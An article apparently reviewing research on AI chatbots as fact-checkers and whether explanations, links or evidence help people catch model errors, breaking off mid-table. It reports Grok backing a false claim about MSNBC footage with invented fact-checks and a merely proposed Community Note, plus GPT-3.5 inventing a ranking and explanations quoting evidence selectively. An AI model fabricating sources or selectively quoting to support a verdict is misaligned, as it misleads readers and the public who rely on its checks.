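Help from a better chatbot may still make people less accurate right after they stop using it. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), people discussed news items with an AI in repeated sessions. They were 21 points more accurate while they had its help. But when they judged new items alone straight after a session, their accuracy had dropped by 15.3 points by the fourth week, mostly because they missed more of the fake items. Their accuracy before each session hardly changed, so the drop looks more like a temporary loss of vigilance than a lost skill. The researchers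 suggest that people who had learned to trust the AI for verification stopped scrutinizing suspicious claims themselves.

### Asking Grok whether a post is true

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign who sees the model's answer, so they can measure its effect. But they also choose the headlines, which determines how often the model is wrong. Records of what people ask models on social media contain the real mix of claims and errors, but they seldom show whether anyone believed the reply.

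The richest records of model fact-checks on social media come from X, formerly Twitter. Since March 2025, users have been able to tag Grok, xAI's chatbot, under any post to ask whether it is true, and Grok replies publicly within seconds. Perplexity, an AI search company, runs a similar bot there. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1,671,841 fact-checking requests in English to the two bots between February and September 2025, or 7.6% of all interactions with them. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, used a language model to classify 169,137 exchanges in many languages from the first three months and put the share of verification requests at 17.8%. More than three quarters of the users in their sample called on Grok only once, and its replies typically reached few people besides the asker.

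Renault and colleagues compared the bots' answers with human fact-checkers' ratings of 100 posts. Grok agreed with a fact-checker 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%. The fact-checkers agreed with each other only 64.0% of the time, so Grok was not necessarily wrong on the other 45.5% of posts. Even a bot that rated posts exactly as one fact-checker did would agree with another only about 64% of the time.

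Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, cite a later version of the study, with 188 posts, in which the gap had almost closed. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. Part of the change may come from which Grok the researchers tested, since in the earlier version Grok did better when they queried it through its API than when it replied on X.

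Renault and colleagues also found that on 13.6% of the posts both bots rated, one bot called the post true and the other called it false. If each of those posts was either true or false, one bot was wrong each time, so the two bots' average error rate on the posts they both rated must be at least 6.8%. The real rate is probably higher, because both bots can make the same mistake.

Renault and colleagues also ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Fact-checks by the bots shifted people's beliefs towards the truth about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies, a much better result than the one for ChatGPT in 2023. This is an average, so the fact-checks could still have done harm on posts where the bot was wrong. Participants' responses depended on their party when they knew that a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew that it came from Perplexity. In the records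 from X, too, people who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans, and people who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats.

### Doubt about true posts

The experiment on ChatGPT suggests that how a fact-checker treats true claims matters a lot, and such claims are common among those people question on X. Wack and Warren collected a 10% sample of requests to Grok from January and February 2026 that contained phrases such as "is this true". Among the 24,439 posts for which they recovered an answer, Grok called 40.0% true, 37.9% false and 20.0% mixed, and declined to judge 2.1%. These are Grok's own verdicts, so they don't establish how many of the posts were true. Some requests were also insincere, since people sometimes tag the bot to mock whoever wrote the post. Excluding those requests raised the share of true verdicts slightly.

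In January 2023, ChatGPT gave uncertain answers about 15 of 40 headlines, whereas Grok almost always gave a verdict, including "mixed" for posts that were partly right. Someone who asks a chatbot today is therefore less likely to get the uncertain answers that raised belief in false headlines, and more likely to get a clear verdict that may be wrong.

To check Grok's verdicts, the researchers had a Perplexity model with web search judge a sample of the same posts. Among the posts it could resolve, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. Agreement between two models that search the same web is weaker evidence than agreement with people, but there was no sign that Grok confirmed or rejected whatever users asked about.

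The reasons Grok gave for these verdicts were often hard to check. Grok named a source or gave a link in only 30.4% of the answers. It referred to unnamed reports or searches in 59.8% and offered no evidence in 9.8%. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, classified the answers, so the percentages are approximate. Still, they suggest that most people who asked Grok got the kind of explanation that Si and colleagues tested without passages.

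The questioned posts seldom carried any other correction. Only 3.3% of the 29,294 had a visible note from Community Notes, X's system in which users write notes on posts and other users rate them. A note can appear only if it marks a post as misleading, so a reader who wrongly doubts a true post will never see a note confirming it. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, reports an estimate by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou that activity on Community Notes in the three months after Grok's arrival was below the level they projected without it. If people are replacing the notes with Grok, its errors will matter more.

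One such error spread widely in October 2025. *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on "fact Checking AI"*, from That's Nonsense, describes how users asked Grok about aerial footage that MSNBC had just broadcast. Grok told them that the footage dated from 2017 and that MSNBC was misleading viewers. It cited multiple fact-checks that did not exist and a Community Note that had only been proposed. Politicians including Senator Ted Cruz accused the channel of lying. The footage was from October 2025, as Grok later acknowledged, and Cruz deleted his post. Grok supported a wrong answer with invented fact-checks, as GPT-3.5 did with its invented ranking of Joe Torre, but Grok's audience was much larger. Fast-moving news is particularly risky. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes similar trouble in June 2025, when false footage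 of strikes was circulating and X users turned to Grok to check it.

### Audits of how assistants report the news

In an audit, researchers ask chatbots a set of questions and grade the answers. This gives an error rate for known models and dates, but it can't show how the errors affect people's beliefs because no readers take part. The rate also depends heavily on the questions and on what counts as an error.

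The largest audit of AI answers about news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded answers by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They evaluated more than 3,000 answers in June and July 2025, according to an accompanying guide by the EBU and BBC. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers.

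Sourcing was the largest component of that figure, which is often taken for an error rate. Significant sourcing problems appeared in 31% of answers, for instance when an assistant attributed a claim to a broadcaster that had not made it. Gemini had them in 72% of its answers and every other assistant in fewer than 25%. Accuracy is more relevant to someone who wants to know whether a claim is true, and 20% of answers had major accuracy errors, such as invented details and outdated information, according to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* on journalism.co.uk. Even that 20% isn't a rate of wrong verdicts, because most news questions don't ask for a verdict, and an answer can get a detail wrong and the main point right.

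Some errors did concern the main point. Reporter.gr's *Διεθνής μελέτη αποκαλύπτει σοβαρά λάθη και παραπληροφόρηση από βοηθούς Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης*, a Greek news report on the audit, gives examples. Copilot gave the wrong results for Portugal's parliamentary elections because it overlooked the May 2025 vote. Gemini denied that two Boeing astronauts had been stranded on the International Space Station and dismissed the story as a misinterpretation. Someone who had used Gemini to check the story would have believed it was false. Calling a true story false was also the kind of mistake that did the most damage in the experiment with ChatGPT.

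The assistants had improved a little. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that 51% of answers had significant problems in a February 2025 BBC study, compared with 37% in the EBU audit. The 37% must cover only the answers comparable to those in the BBC study, since the share for the whole audit was 45%.

Audits in 2026 have produced very different results. In May, Forum AI, a startup that evaluates chatbots, published the results of asking ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, and nearly 52% of Grok's did. The company also said that the answers with the most professional appearance and the strongest-looking citations were the most likely to contain hidden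 errors. If that is right, readers who judge an explanation by its polish will trust the wrong ones. But Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, so any errors in the grading would affect the percentages.

In August, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found much better results. They put 30 questions, each based on a false story, to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. Huo (2026) reports in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods. They were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically, although the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

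Much of the difference from Forum AI's results probably comes from the choice of questions. NPR and NewsGuard used known falsehoods, so a chatbot that rejected every unfamiliar story would have passed. The January 2023 version of ChatGPT would have done well on such a test, since it labeled 18 of 20 false headlines as false, but it gave readers no advantage because it could confirm so few of the true ones.

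## Showing the evidence next to the explanation

Most of Grok's fact-checks on X name no source, so readers have only the explanation to judge them by. Other assistants attach links or quote passages, and it seems reasonable to expect that people who can see the evidence will notice when an explanation misuses it. The experiment by Si and colleagues didn't settle whether they do, because the gain from adding passages to a wrong explanation could have been due to chance. Three larger experiments have since tested passages in place of an explanation, links under it, and documents on the same screen.

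### Passages in place of an explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency CSIRO, studied people checking answers that a model has extracted from a document, as lawyers and medical researchers increasingly do. Their 162 American participants each checked 15 answers about three articles on threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. All the answers extracted by GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, were right, so the researchers also had it write plausible wrong ones, which made up about 30% of the answers each person saw. One wrong answer placed a Scottish study of the capercaillie, a large grouse, in Alberta, Canada.

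One group had the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that a keyword search ranked closest to the answer. The third had only an explanation written by GPT-OSS-20B, which the researchers had told to justify the answer.

| Checked the answers with | Time per correct judgment | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 71.5% | 91% | 74% |
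| Three passages | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 64.7% | 84% | 81% |
| Explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 86.5% | 98% | 41% |

The last two columns are estimates calculated from the other numbers, because the researchers show the accuracy on wrong answers only in a chart. If A is overall accuracy, C is the share of answers accepted, R and W are the accuracy on right and wrong answers, and exactly 30% of the answers are wrong, then A = 0.7R + 0.3W and C = 0.7R + 0.3(1 − W), so W = (A − C + 0.3)/0.6.

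The differences in overall accuracy were small enough to be chance (p = 0.08), but the difference on wrong answers was not (p < 0.001). People with an explanation missed about six in ten wrong answers and made up for it by accepting nearly every right one. At these rates, people with explanations would be more accurate than people with passages if the model were right more than about 74% of the time, close to the 70% threshold in the experiment by Si and colleagues. If the model were right 95% of the time, people with explanations would judge about 95% of the answers correctly, no better than someone who accepted every answer and caught no errors.

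The explanation group had a good reason to be trusting. The researchers told participants that "a different AI" would check each answer and explain whether it thought the answer was correct, but the prompt asked GPT-OSS-20B to justify each answer. The model sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong anyway, and the researchers kept those explanations, so some participants got unintended warnings. Without those warnings, the 41% would probably be lower.

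People shown the explanations didn't trust them more than the other groups trusted the article or the passages. But they trusted the AI that had produced the answers more, rating it 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 in the article group and 4.3 in the passages group. Irons and colleagues suggest that people who accept more answers conclude that the system is accurate, and then check less.

In an exploratory analysis, the kind of support made no difference to accuracy on short answers, such as a location. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with an explanation. They were also somewhat more accurate than people with passages, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.08). Three paragraphs may not contain everything a summary draws on, and people seem to have rejected answers they couldn't confirm.

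The figures cover only cases in which participants opened the support, which many people would skip in ordinary use. The researchers dropped articles for which a participant had not opened the support, and replaced participants who had skipped it on two or more articles.

### Links that most people never open

In the experiment where an explanation raised agreement with wrong answers, Kim and colleagues also tested links. Half of the replies came with three clickable sources, which the researchers drew at random from those Perplexity returned for the same prompts. All the sources were real and relevant, and they tended to be accurate.

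| Reply | Accuracy when the model was right | Accuracy when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Links made people more accurate both when the model was right and when it was wrong, while explanations did not do so in both cases. But when the model was wrong, adding an explanation to the links erased almost nine of the ten points that the links had gained. People who got an explanation with links, the usual format of a chatbot that searches the web, caught about as many errors as people who got only the answer. Links with an explanation still lead to higher overall accuracy than links alone once the model is right more than about 57% of the time, because the explanation helps more when the answer is right.

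People clicked a link in only 26% of the replies that included links. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked, while 45 clicked every time and accounted for more than half of the replies in which anyone clicked. When the model was wrong, people who clicked were right only 37.0% of the time, even though the source they opened was probably accurate. People were right 24.2% of the time when they ignored the links and 19.5% when the reply had none. Since people chose whether to click, the 13-point difference between clicking and ignoring the links may partly reflect what kind of people clicked. People who clicked also spent about twice as long on the question (2.11 minutes against 1.08).

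By these numbers, almost half of the benefit of links on wrong answers came from people who didn't click on them. This could be chance, since the difference between 24.2% and 19.5% is not quite significant in a rough test. *Show me the evidence* suggests another explanation, that links may help because the sources look credible rather than because of what they contain. But a credible-looking link should make a wrong answer more convincing, and some participants wrote that links made an answer more believable. Others wrote that they had rejected answers because there were no links.

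Three of the experiment's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but its own figures, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at roughly half. People were right 30.3% of the time when the wrong explanation contradicted itself and 16.7% when it was consistent (p = 0.002). They were right about 27% of the time with no explanation, so the contradictions seem mainly to have cancelled the harm done by a wrong explanation. The comparison rests on only three questions with contradictory explanations, which may also have been easier than the other nine.

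Before this experiment, Kim and colleagues had watched 16 people over video calls as they used ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of 48 tasks, and people adopted the wrong answer in nine of those. In one task, people had to find how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled with each square. ChatGPT used the wrong board size, and a participant who had first accepted the answer corrected it after checking the sources. By comparison, when people repeated the tasks with follow-up prompts such as "Explain step by step", their answers changed in only three of 47 cases, though their confidence rose in 19.

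In these calls, people checked sources 64% of the time. The same researchers found a rate of 26% online, which suggests that people are much more likely to open a source when someone is watching.

### Two documents on the same screen

In *Show me the evidence*, Greta Warren and three colleagues at the University of Copenhagen made it easier to check a model's sources. They showed 208 people from Prolific eight claims each, taken from professional fact-checking sites such as Snopes. Each claim came with a verdict from Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model from Alibaba, and the model's confidence as a percentage. Participants could open two boxes on the same screen to read extracts from the web documents the model had used. The researchers chose the claims so that the model was right on four and wrong on four.

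Participants saw one of three kinds of text under the verdict:

- a verdict explanation, which gave reasons for the verdict and quoted the documents;
- an uncertainty explanation, which listed the points in the documents that raised or lowered the model's certainty;
- no explanation, only a sentence that repeated the verdict and the percentage.

The researchers first planned to ask whether each claim was true or false, but in three trial sessions, people tended to read the documents and ignore the model. So the researchers changed the question to whether participants would "use the AI prediction" or "do more research", and limited each claim to five minutes. These changes make the results hard to compare with other experiments. Someone who chose more research may have thought the verdict was wrong or only been unsure. The researchers asked participants for their reasons but don't report how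 often people gave each one.

| | Verdict explanation | Uncertainty explanation | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| Difference | 36.6 points | 39.3 points | 37.3 points |
| People who opened all the evidence | 57% | 55% | 83% |

The kind of explanation made no significant difference to how often people used the verdict (p = 0.16) or how well they told right verdicts from wrong ones. Only three of the 208 participants never opened a document, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. But people who were given an explanation were much less likely to open every document, so the explanation partly replaced the evidence. The same may have happened with the participants who ignored the links in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

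Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations don't necessarily lead to over-reliance when people have the evidence. Their data are compatible with that, but don't rule out the usual increase in over-reliance. Verdict explanations raised the use of wrong verdicts by 4.0 points over no explanation, with a margin of error of roughly eight points either way. Explanations without links raised it by about as much in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. Every group in the Warren experiment had documents, so it can't show that the documents protected anyone. People still accepted 36% of the wrong verdicts.

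### How hard the errors were to spot

The researchers print all eight claims with their documents and explanations, so we can see what an attentive reader could have noticed. For each of the four wrong verdicts, at least one document plainly contradicted the model.

Qwen labeled as true the claim that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics, although one document's answer to the question was "Yes, but not all tea bags." The verdict explanation omitted that sentence and quoted the next one, about the "vast majority of brands". Qwen also labeled as false the claim that Lagan Valley is one of the least wooded areas in Northern Ireland, although a document concluded that it was "fair to say" so. In a third case, the error was visible from the explanation alone. It supported the claim that Cristiano Ronaldo was the only European captain without a rainbow armband at the Euro 2020 football tournament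 with a quotation that placed him "among many other captains who wore normal armbands".

The remaining claim was that the economy is the top issue for college students, and both documents described polls that put it first. The appendix gives the model's verdict as "True" in one place and "False" elsewhere. "False" fits the explanations and the design, so "True" is probably a misprint. If participants did see "True", one of the four verdicts counted as wrong was correct.

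An error is easy to catch when the sentence that refutes it is a click away in a short extract. Errors are probably harder to catch in long documents, or when the search has missed the decisive source, as it did for some of the claims that Si and colleagues used. Warren and colleagues suspect that explanations that quote the evidence make mistakes easier to notice, but they warn that a selective quotation could still be very persuasive. The tea-bag explanation was selective in this way, but they don't report results for each claim, so we can't tell whether it misled more people.

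One of the four right verdicts was also open to dispute. The claim was that a windmill "could" spin until it falls apart without producing as much energy as it took to build. Qwen called this false, which the researchers counted as correct, but according to a document, this may be true of poorly placed windmills. A careful reader had good reason to ask for more research, which would count against them in the experiment.

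### Explaining the model's uncertainty

Warren and colleagues expected uncertainty explanations to reduce over-reliance by pointing to conflicts in the evidence. People relied on wrong verdicts less often with uncertainty explanations than with verdict explanations (32.1% against 39.5%, with a p-value of about 0.07 in a rough test), but they also relied on right verdicts less often (71.4% against 76.1%). The uncertainty explanations may have mostly made people more cautious in general, while hardly improving their ability to tell good verdicts from bad.

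The explanations themselves may be part of the reason. The model first identified pairs of phrases that agreed or conflicted, then described how each pair affected its certainty. Some explanations were hard to follow, and some were inaccurate. One misquoted a claim about support for background checks on gun buyers, changing 82% of gun owners to 18%. A participant wrote that the explanations were sometimes very helpful and sometimes "very contradictory and confused".

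The plain percentage had more influence than either kind of explanation. People used 62.6% of the verdicts with a certainty above 50% and 46.5% of those below. In this experiment the percentage didn't indicate whether a verdict was right, because the researchers had picked two right and two wrong verdicts at each level of certainty. It was also easy to misread. The researchers calculated it from how evenly the model spread its probability over three options: true, false and not enough information. The model's top option must have a probability of at least a third, so the "31%" on the windmill verdict can't be the chance the model gave to "false". Someone who read it that way would have thought the verdict more likely wrong than right.

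People who trusted the system more used its verdicts more (r = 0.43) and said they relied more on explanations (r = 0.26) and less on the documents (r = −0.29). The paper also reports negative correlations between trust and use of the verdicts within each of the three groups, which contradicts the overall figure. These average −0.29, the same as the overall correlation for the documents, so the paper probably mislabels them. The most trusting users, who have the most to gain from the evidence, seem to consult it least. But the researchers measured trust at the end, so what people read in the documents may have lowered it.

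### Why a window may work differently from a link

About two thirds of the people in the Copenhagen experiment opened every document, while most participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues never clicked a link. Warren and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which people clicked links only about 7% of the time, even for health questions. None of these studies randomly assigned people to get the same evidence either in a window or behind a link, so explanations for the gap are partly guesswork.

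The most obvious difference between the links and the boxes is the effort they required. A link takes readers to another page, where they have to find the relevant passage, and people who followed links spent an extra minute on each question. The boxes held a few preselected sentences, and the explanations referred to them as "Evidence 1" and "Evidence 2", so readers knew where to look. Participants in both experiments earned a fixed payment, so spending more time reading lowered their hourly pay.

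The tasks also differed. Warren and colleagues asked people to imagine that their job was to release assessments of claims. After each decision, they asked which information people had used, listing "evidence" as an option. That question alone may have reminded people to open the boxes. Kim and colleagues asked trivia questions based on children's books of facts, where little depended on the answer.

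A link also tells readers who published the information, even if they don't open it. The researchers tried to hide the sources in the boxes so that people's opinions of particular outlets wouldn't affect the results, and they told participants to treat all the documents as reasonably reliable. Participants complained that they couldn't fully trust evidence without a source. Some tried to guess its quality from the style or the presence of statistics, which is risky. One of the two tea-bag documents stated that a single tea bag releases 11.6 billion microplastics into a cup, but both came from companies promoting their own plastic-free tea. The company names were still in the text, but a reader following the instructions would have ignored them.

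Finally, the system or its designers choose which evidence appears in the window. If the search returns only passages that agree with the verdict, a reader who opens all of them will find nothing wrong. A link at least leads to the whole page, including the parts the model left out. For summaries, the full article worked better than an explanation in the experiment by Irons and colleagues, which suggests that access to the whole text matters most when the answer depends on several parts of it.

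### What journalists and fact-checkers need

Nearly all of these participants were members of the public doing paid studies. There is less evidence on professionals, who might use explanations differently because they check claims for a living and have more to lose from an error.

Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Transparency*, tested several explanation features in AI fact-checking tools with 406 people, including crowdworkers and journalists. The features made the tools seem clearer and more useful, but didn't consistently make people more accurate and could make them overconfident. Both experts and lay people interpreted the features in their own ways, so results varied more from person to person with the features than without them. The researchers recommend training and other measures alongside explanations.

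It is unclear how far the result applies to journalists. BIFOLD, an AI research institute in Berlin, describes the paper as a continuation of earlier work that included a 2024 study with more than 400 crowdworkers and 27 journalists. The similar numbers suggest that the two papers share participants, and that journalists were a small minority. According to Warren and colleagues, the 2024 study found that plain-language explanations could help lay people spot untrustworthy articles as accurately as professional journalists, but could also lead to over-reliance.

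Explanations also seemed more helpful than they were in the Copenhagen experiment, where people rated verdict explanations as more useful than no explanation (5.12 against 4.70 out of 7) but made no better decisions with them. This is a reason to be careful with studies that only ask professionals for their opinion of a tool. In *Explainable Automatic Fact-Checking for Journalists Augmentation in the Wild*, 103 professional journalists, 93% of them with fact-checking experience, evaluated a system that writes a full article to explain each verdict. The researchers report that the study validated the system's transparency and the quality of its texts, and stress the importance of clear source selection and checks for bias. Such ratings show what journalists find convincing, which can include wrong explanations.

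Warren and two of her colleagues also interviewed professional fact-checkers for an earlier study and found that they need to understand how a system reaches its verdict to use it effectively. Warren and colleagues add that fact-checkers rely heavily on judging how credible a source is, which is difficult to build into an automated tool because these judgments vary from person to person. Their experiment left out source names, so it doesn't show what professionals could do with evidence they can trace.

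An ordinary explanation can't meet the first of these needs, because it need not describe how the model reached its verdict. Many people don't know this. Nine of the 16 people Kim and colleagues interviewed at least sometimes took ChatGPT's explanations as accounts of how it had reached its answer, especially when they came in numbered steps or with sources. Most of those who rejected the idea knew a lot about language models. An uncertainty explanation is meant to go further by listing what moved the model's certainty. For the tea-bag claim, it listed three points from the documents, all of which lowered the model's certainty that the claim was true, but it didn't explain why the model was still 73% certain.

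## Which explanations let a reader catch the error

Warren and colleagues showed people what had raised and lowered a model's certainty, but people still used about a third of its wrong verdicts. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a possible reason. It argues that an explanation improves a decision only if it makes the answer easier to verify. For a single decision, Fok and Weld think it matters much less whether the explanation describes how the system reached its answer.

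### Explanations that work like a route through a maze

Their main example is a maze. Someone who learns only that the maze has a way out must either trust the AI system or solve the maze. If the system also draws a route, the person can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. This takes only as many steps as the route has, while finding a route may take a long search.

An explanation that lets the reader check the answer can help even when the assistant is usually wrong. Suppose someone labels images correctly 80% of the time, and an assistant is right only 10% of the time but explains its answers so that the person can always tell whether they are right. The person accepts the correct 10% and labels the rest alone, so their accuracy is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%. If they couldn't use the explanations to check the answers, they couldn't pick out that 10%.

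Checking an explanation can often show that its argument is bad without showing that the verdict is wrong. People who reject every badly argued verdict will therefore reject some correct ones, as some readers did in the experiment by Si and colleagues.

Fok and Weld support their view with results for 29 tasks from earlier studies, such as predicting reoffending or answering quiz questions. They judged that the explanation did not allow verification in 24 of the tasks, and in none of these did the person and the system together clearly do better than either alone. In the other five, the explanation did allow verification, and the pair always did better than either alone. This evidence is weakened by the fact that Fok and Weld classified the tasks themselves and some cases were close. For example, they classified two experiments with multiple-choice questions about long texts differently.

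According to research on how groups solve problems, a member who has the right answer can convince the others if four conditions hold. The group shares a language or a mathematical system, it has enough information to settle the question, the others know enough to recognize a correct solution, and the member has the ability, time and motivation to demonstrate it. When a chatbot explains a factual verdict without a source, the reader usually lacks the information needed to settle the question.

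### When a check is worth the effort

An explanation that people can check helps only if they check it. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) treat over-reliance as a choice, often unconscious, in which people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right.

A simple formula, which is not theirs, makes the trade-off concrete. Let q be how likely the reader thinks it is that the verdict is wrong, s the chance that a check exposes a wrong verdict, v the value of being right and c the cost of the check. Checking pays when

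q × s × v > c.

In Palod and colleagues' experiment on exam problems, people earned $3 for about 20 minutes, or 15 cents a minute, plus 25 cents for each correct judgment. Someone who thinks half the answers are wrong, and that a check would expose half of the errors, gains about 6 cents on average from each check, equal to the base pay for 25 seconds. If only one answer in twenty is wrong, the same check is worth 0.6 cents, or two and a half seconds of base pay. A good explanation can make checks expose more errors or take less time, but as a model becomes more accurate, people have less reason to check at all.

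Someone who stops checking a very accurate model may be acting sensibly, even though the usual measure counts every error they accept as over-reliance. Fok and Weld object to the measure for this reason. They would call reliance appropriate when people follow a system that they can expect to do better than they would alone, whether or not it is right in a particular case.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with mazes that had four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% people scored alone in pilot studies. In the first experiment, with 340 people, half saw only the suggestion and half also saw a highlighted route. When the suggestion was wrong, the route crossed a wall. The route reduced over-reliance in the hardest mazes, which were 50 squares by 50. It made no difference in the easy and medium mazes, although the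 researchers had predicted a reduction in the medium ones too.

In later experiments, over-reliance fell further when the explanation was easier to follow, and it also fell when a correct answer earned more money. The researchers say many earlier studies may have found no benefit because checking an explanation took about as much work as doing the task, so people either did the task themselves or accepted the answer. The mazes were a favorable test for explanations, however, because every wrong explanation contained a visible error and the reader had everything needed to find it.

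### One false claim and two wrong explanations

The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932, so the claim that it opened in the 1920s is false. One model might call the claim true because work on the bridge began in 1923 and lasted more than eight years. Another might call it true, saying that the bridge opened to traffic in March 1929.

The explanation with the building dates contradicts itself, since more than eight years after 1923 is later than 1930. A reader can discover this by doing one sum, without consulting a source. By both accounts, this explanation should help people catch the error if they do the sum, but the experiment by Kim and colleagues showed that many don't.

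A reader can't catch the invented date from the explanation alone, because the explanation is consistent and the date is plausible. The reader has to look up when the bridge opened, which would have settled the claim without any explanation. The precise date may also make the verdict more convincing.

A passage from a reliable source that gives the opening date would let the reader catch the error, because they could compare the two dates in a few seconds. Fok and Weld use a similar example, in which a highlighted sentence from a trusted text shows where Albert Einstein was born. A link to the same source would provide the same information, but fewer people would check it because it takes longer. A two-sided explanation would present a case for both March 1929 and March 1932 and give the reader no way to choose between them, as with Joe Torre's ranking.

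### Arguments for and against an exam answer

In May 2026, Palod and colleagues used newer models to test two-sided explanations, which Si and colleagues had tried with GPT-3.5. They chose maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges, and recruited high-school graduates who would understand the vocabulary but mostly couldn't solve the problems.

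Each of the five groups had about 25 people, who judged whether the AI's answers to eight problems were correct. Four were. All eight came from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, which writes a long chain of intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. One group saw only the answer, another also saw the trace, and a third saw a summary of the trace by GPT-4o-mini. The fourth saw an explanation for the answer that another model, DeepSeek V3, had written afterwards, and the fifth saw DeepSeek V3's explanations both for and against it.

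| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted (recall) | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |

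(Palod and colleagues print slightly different values in different tables. For example, the accuracy for the answer alone is also given as 53.1%, which fits the other columns better.)

They define false trust as the share of the answers people judged correct that were actually wrong. In the notation for overall accuracy, where p is how often the model is right and R and W are people's accuracy where it is right and where it is wrong,

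false trust = (1 − p)(1 − W) / (pR + (1 − p)(1 − W)).

False trust falls when people accept more right answers, even if they catch no more errors. People who read a one-sided explanation accepted more wrong answers than people who saw only the answer (58.0% against 54.2%), but their false trust was lower because they also accepted many more right answers. False trust also depends heavily on p, the model's accuracy. If the model were right on 95% of problems and people responded as they did here, false trust would be between 3% and 5% in every group.

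Palod and colleagues write in their introduction that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone. But in their own table, the answer-only group had the highest false trust. They suggest that people with little knowledge can't judge a bare answer, which is plausible but doesn't make the introduction's claim correct.

They also write in the abstract that only two-sided explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. But traces did equally well by that standard. With either kind of explanation, the acceptance rate was 21 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones, compared with 6 points higher for the answer alone. Traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. Summaries and two-sided explanations both raised acceptance of right answers and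 lowered acceptance of wrong ones.

The differences between groups may be due to chance. With about 200 judgments per group, each accuracy has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the difference between two groups has one of about 5. Palod and colleagues report that the two-sided group beat the answer-only group by about 7 points, with a 95% interval from −2.6 to +17.0. Their mixed-effects model, which allows for differences between people and between problems, gives a p-value of 0.032 for the same comparison. This p-value is probably too low. A model of this kind should normally give a wider interval than a simple count, but a simple count would need about 340 independent judgments per group to give an interval as narrow as the model's.

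The evidence that two-sided explanations reduced over-reliance is even weaker. The share of wrong answers people accepted fell from 54.2% to 46.9%, but this drop has a p-value of 0.16 even in the paper's statistical model. In that model, people accepted fewer wrong answers with two-sided than with one-sided explanations (p = 0.017), though a rough test of the raw percentages gives a p-value of about 0.12.

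Taken at face value, the figures show the same trade-off that Si and colleagues found. The two-sided explanation scored 11 points higher than a one-sided explanation where the AI was wrong and 6 points lower where it was right, so it does better overall only if the AI is right on fewer than about 64% of problems. For GPT-3.5, that threshold was 60%.

The arguments against a correct answer may also have been weaker than those against a wrong one. Palod and colleagues asked DeepSeek V3 why an answer "might" be right and why it "might" be wrong. In their printed example, the answer is correct, and the case against it lists only errors someone could make in the calculation, such as forgetting a factor of one half. An alert reader could notice that it never identifies an actual mistake.

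### Logic questions and visual puzzles

An explanation did expose errors on logic questions. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 university students ten questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, each with four possible answers. The researchers chose six questions that ChatGPT-5 got right and four that it got wrong. Students earned 10 shekels for each correct answer. The researchers counted a recovery when a student rejected the AI's wrong answer and chose the correct one.

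| Shown with ChatGPT-5's answer | Right answers accepted | Recovery from wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
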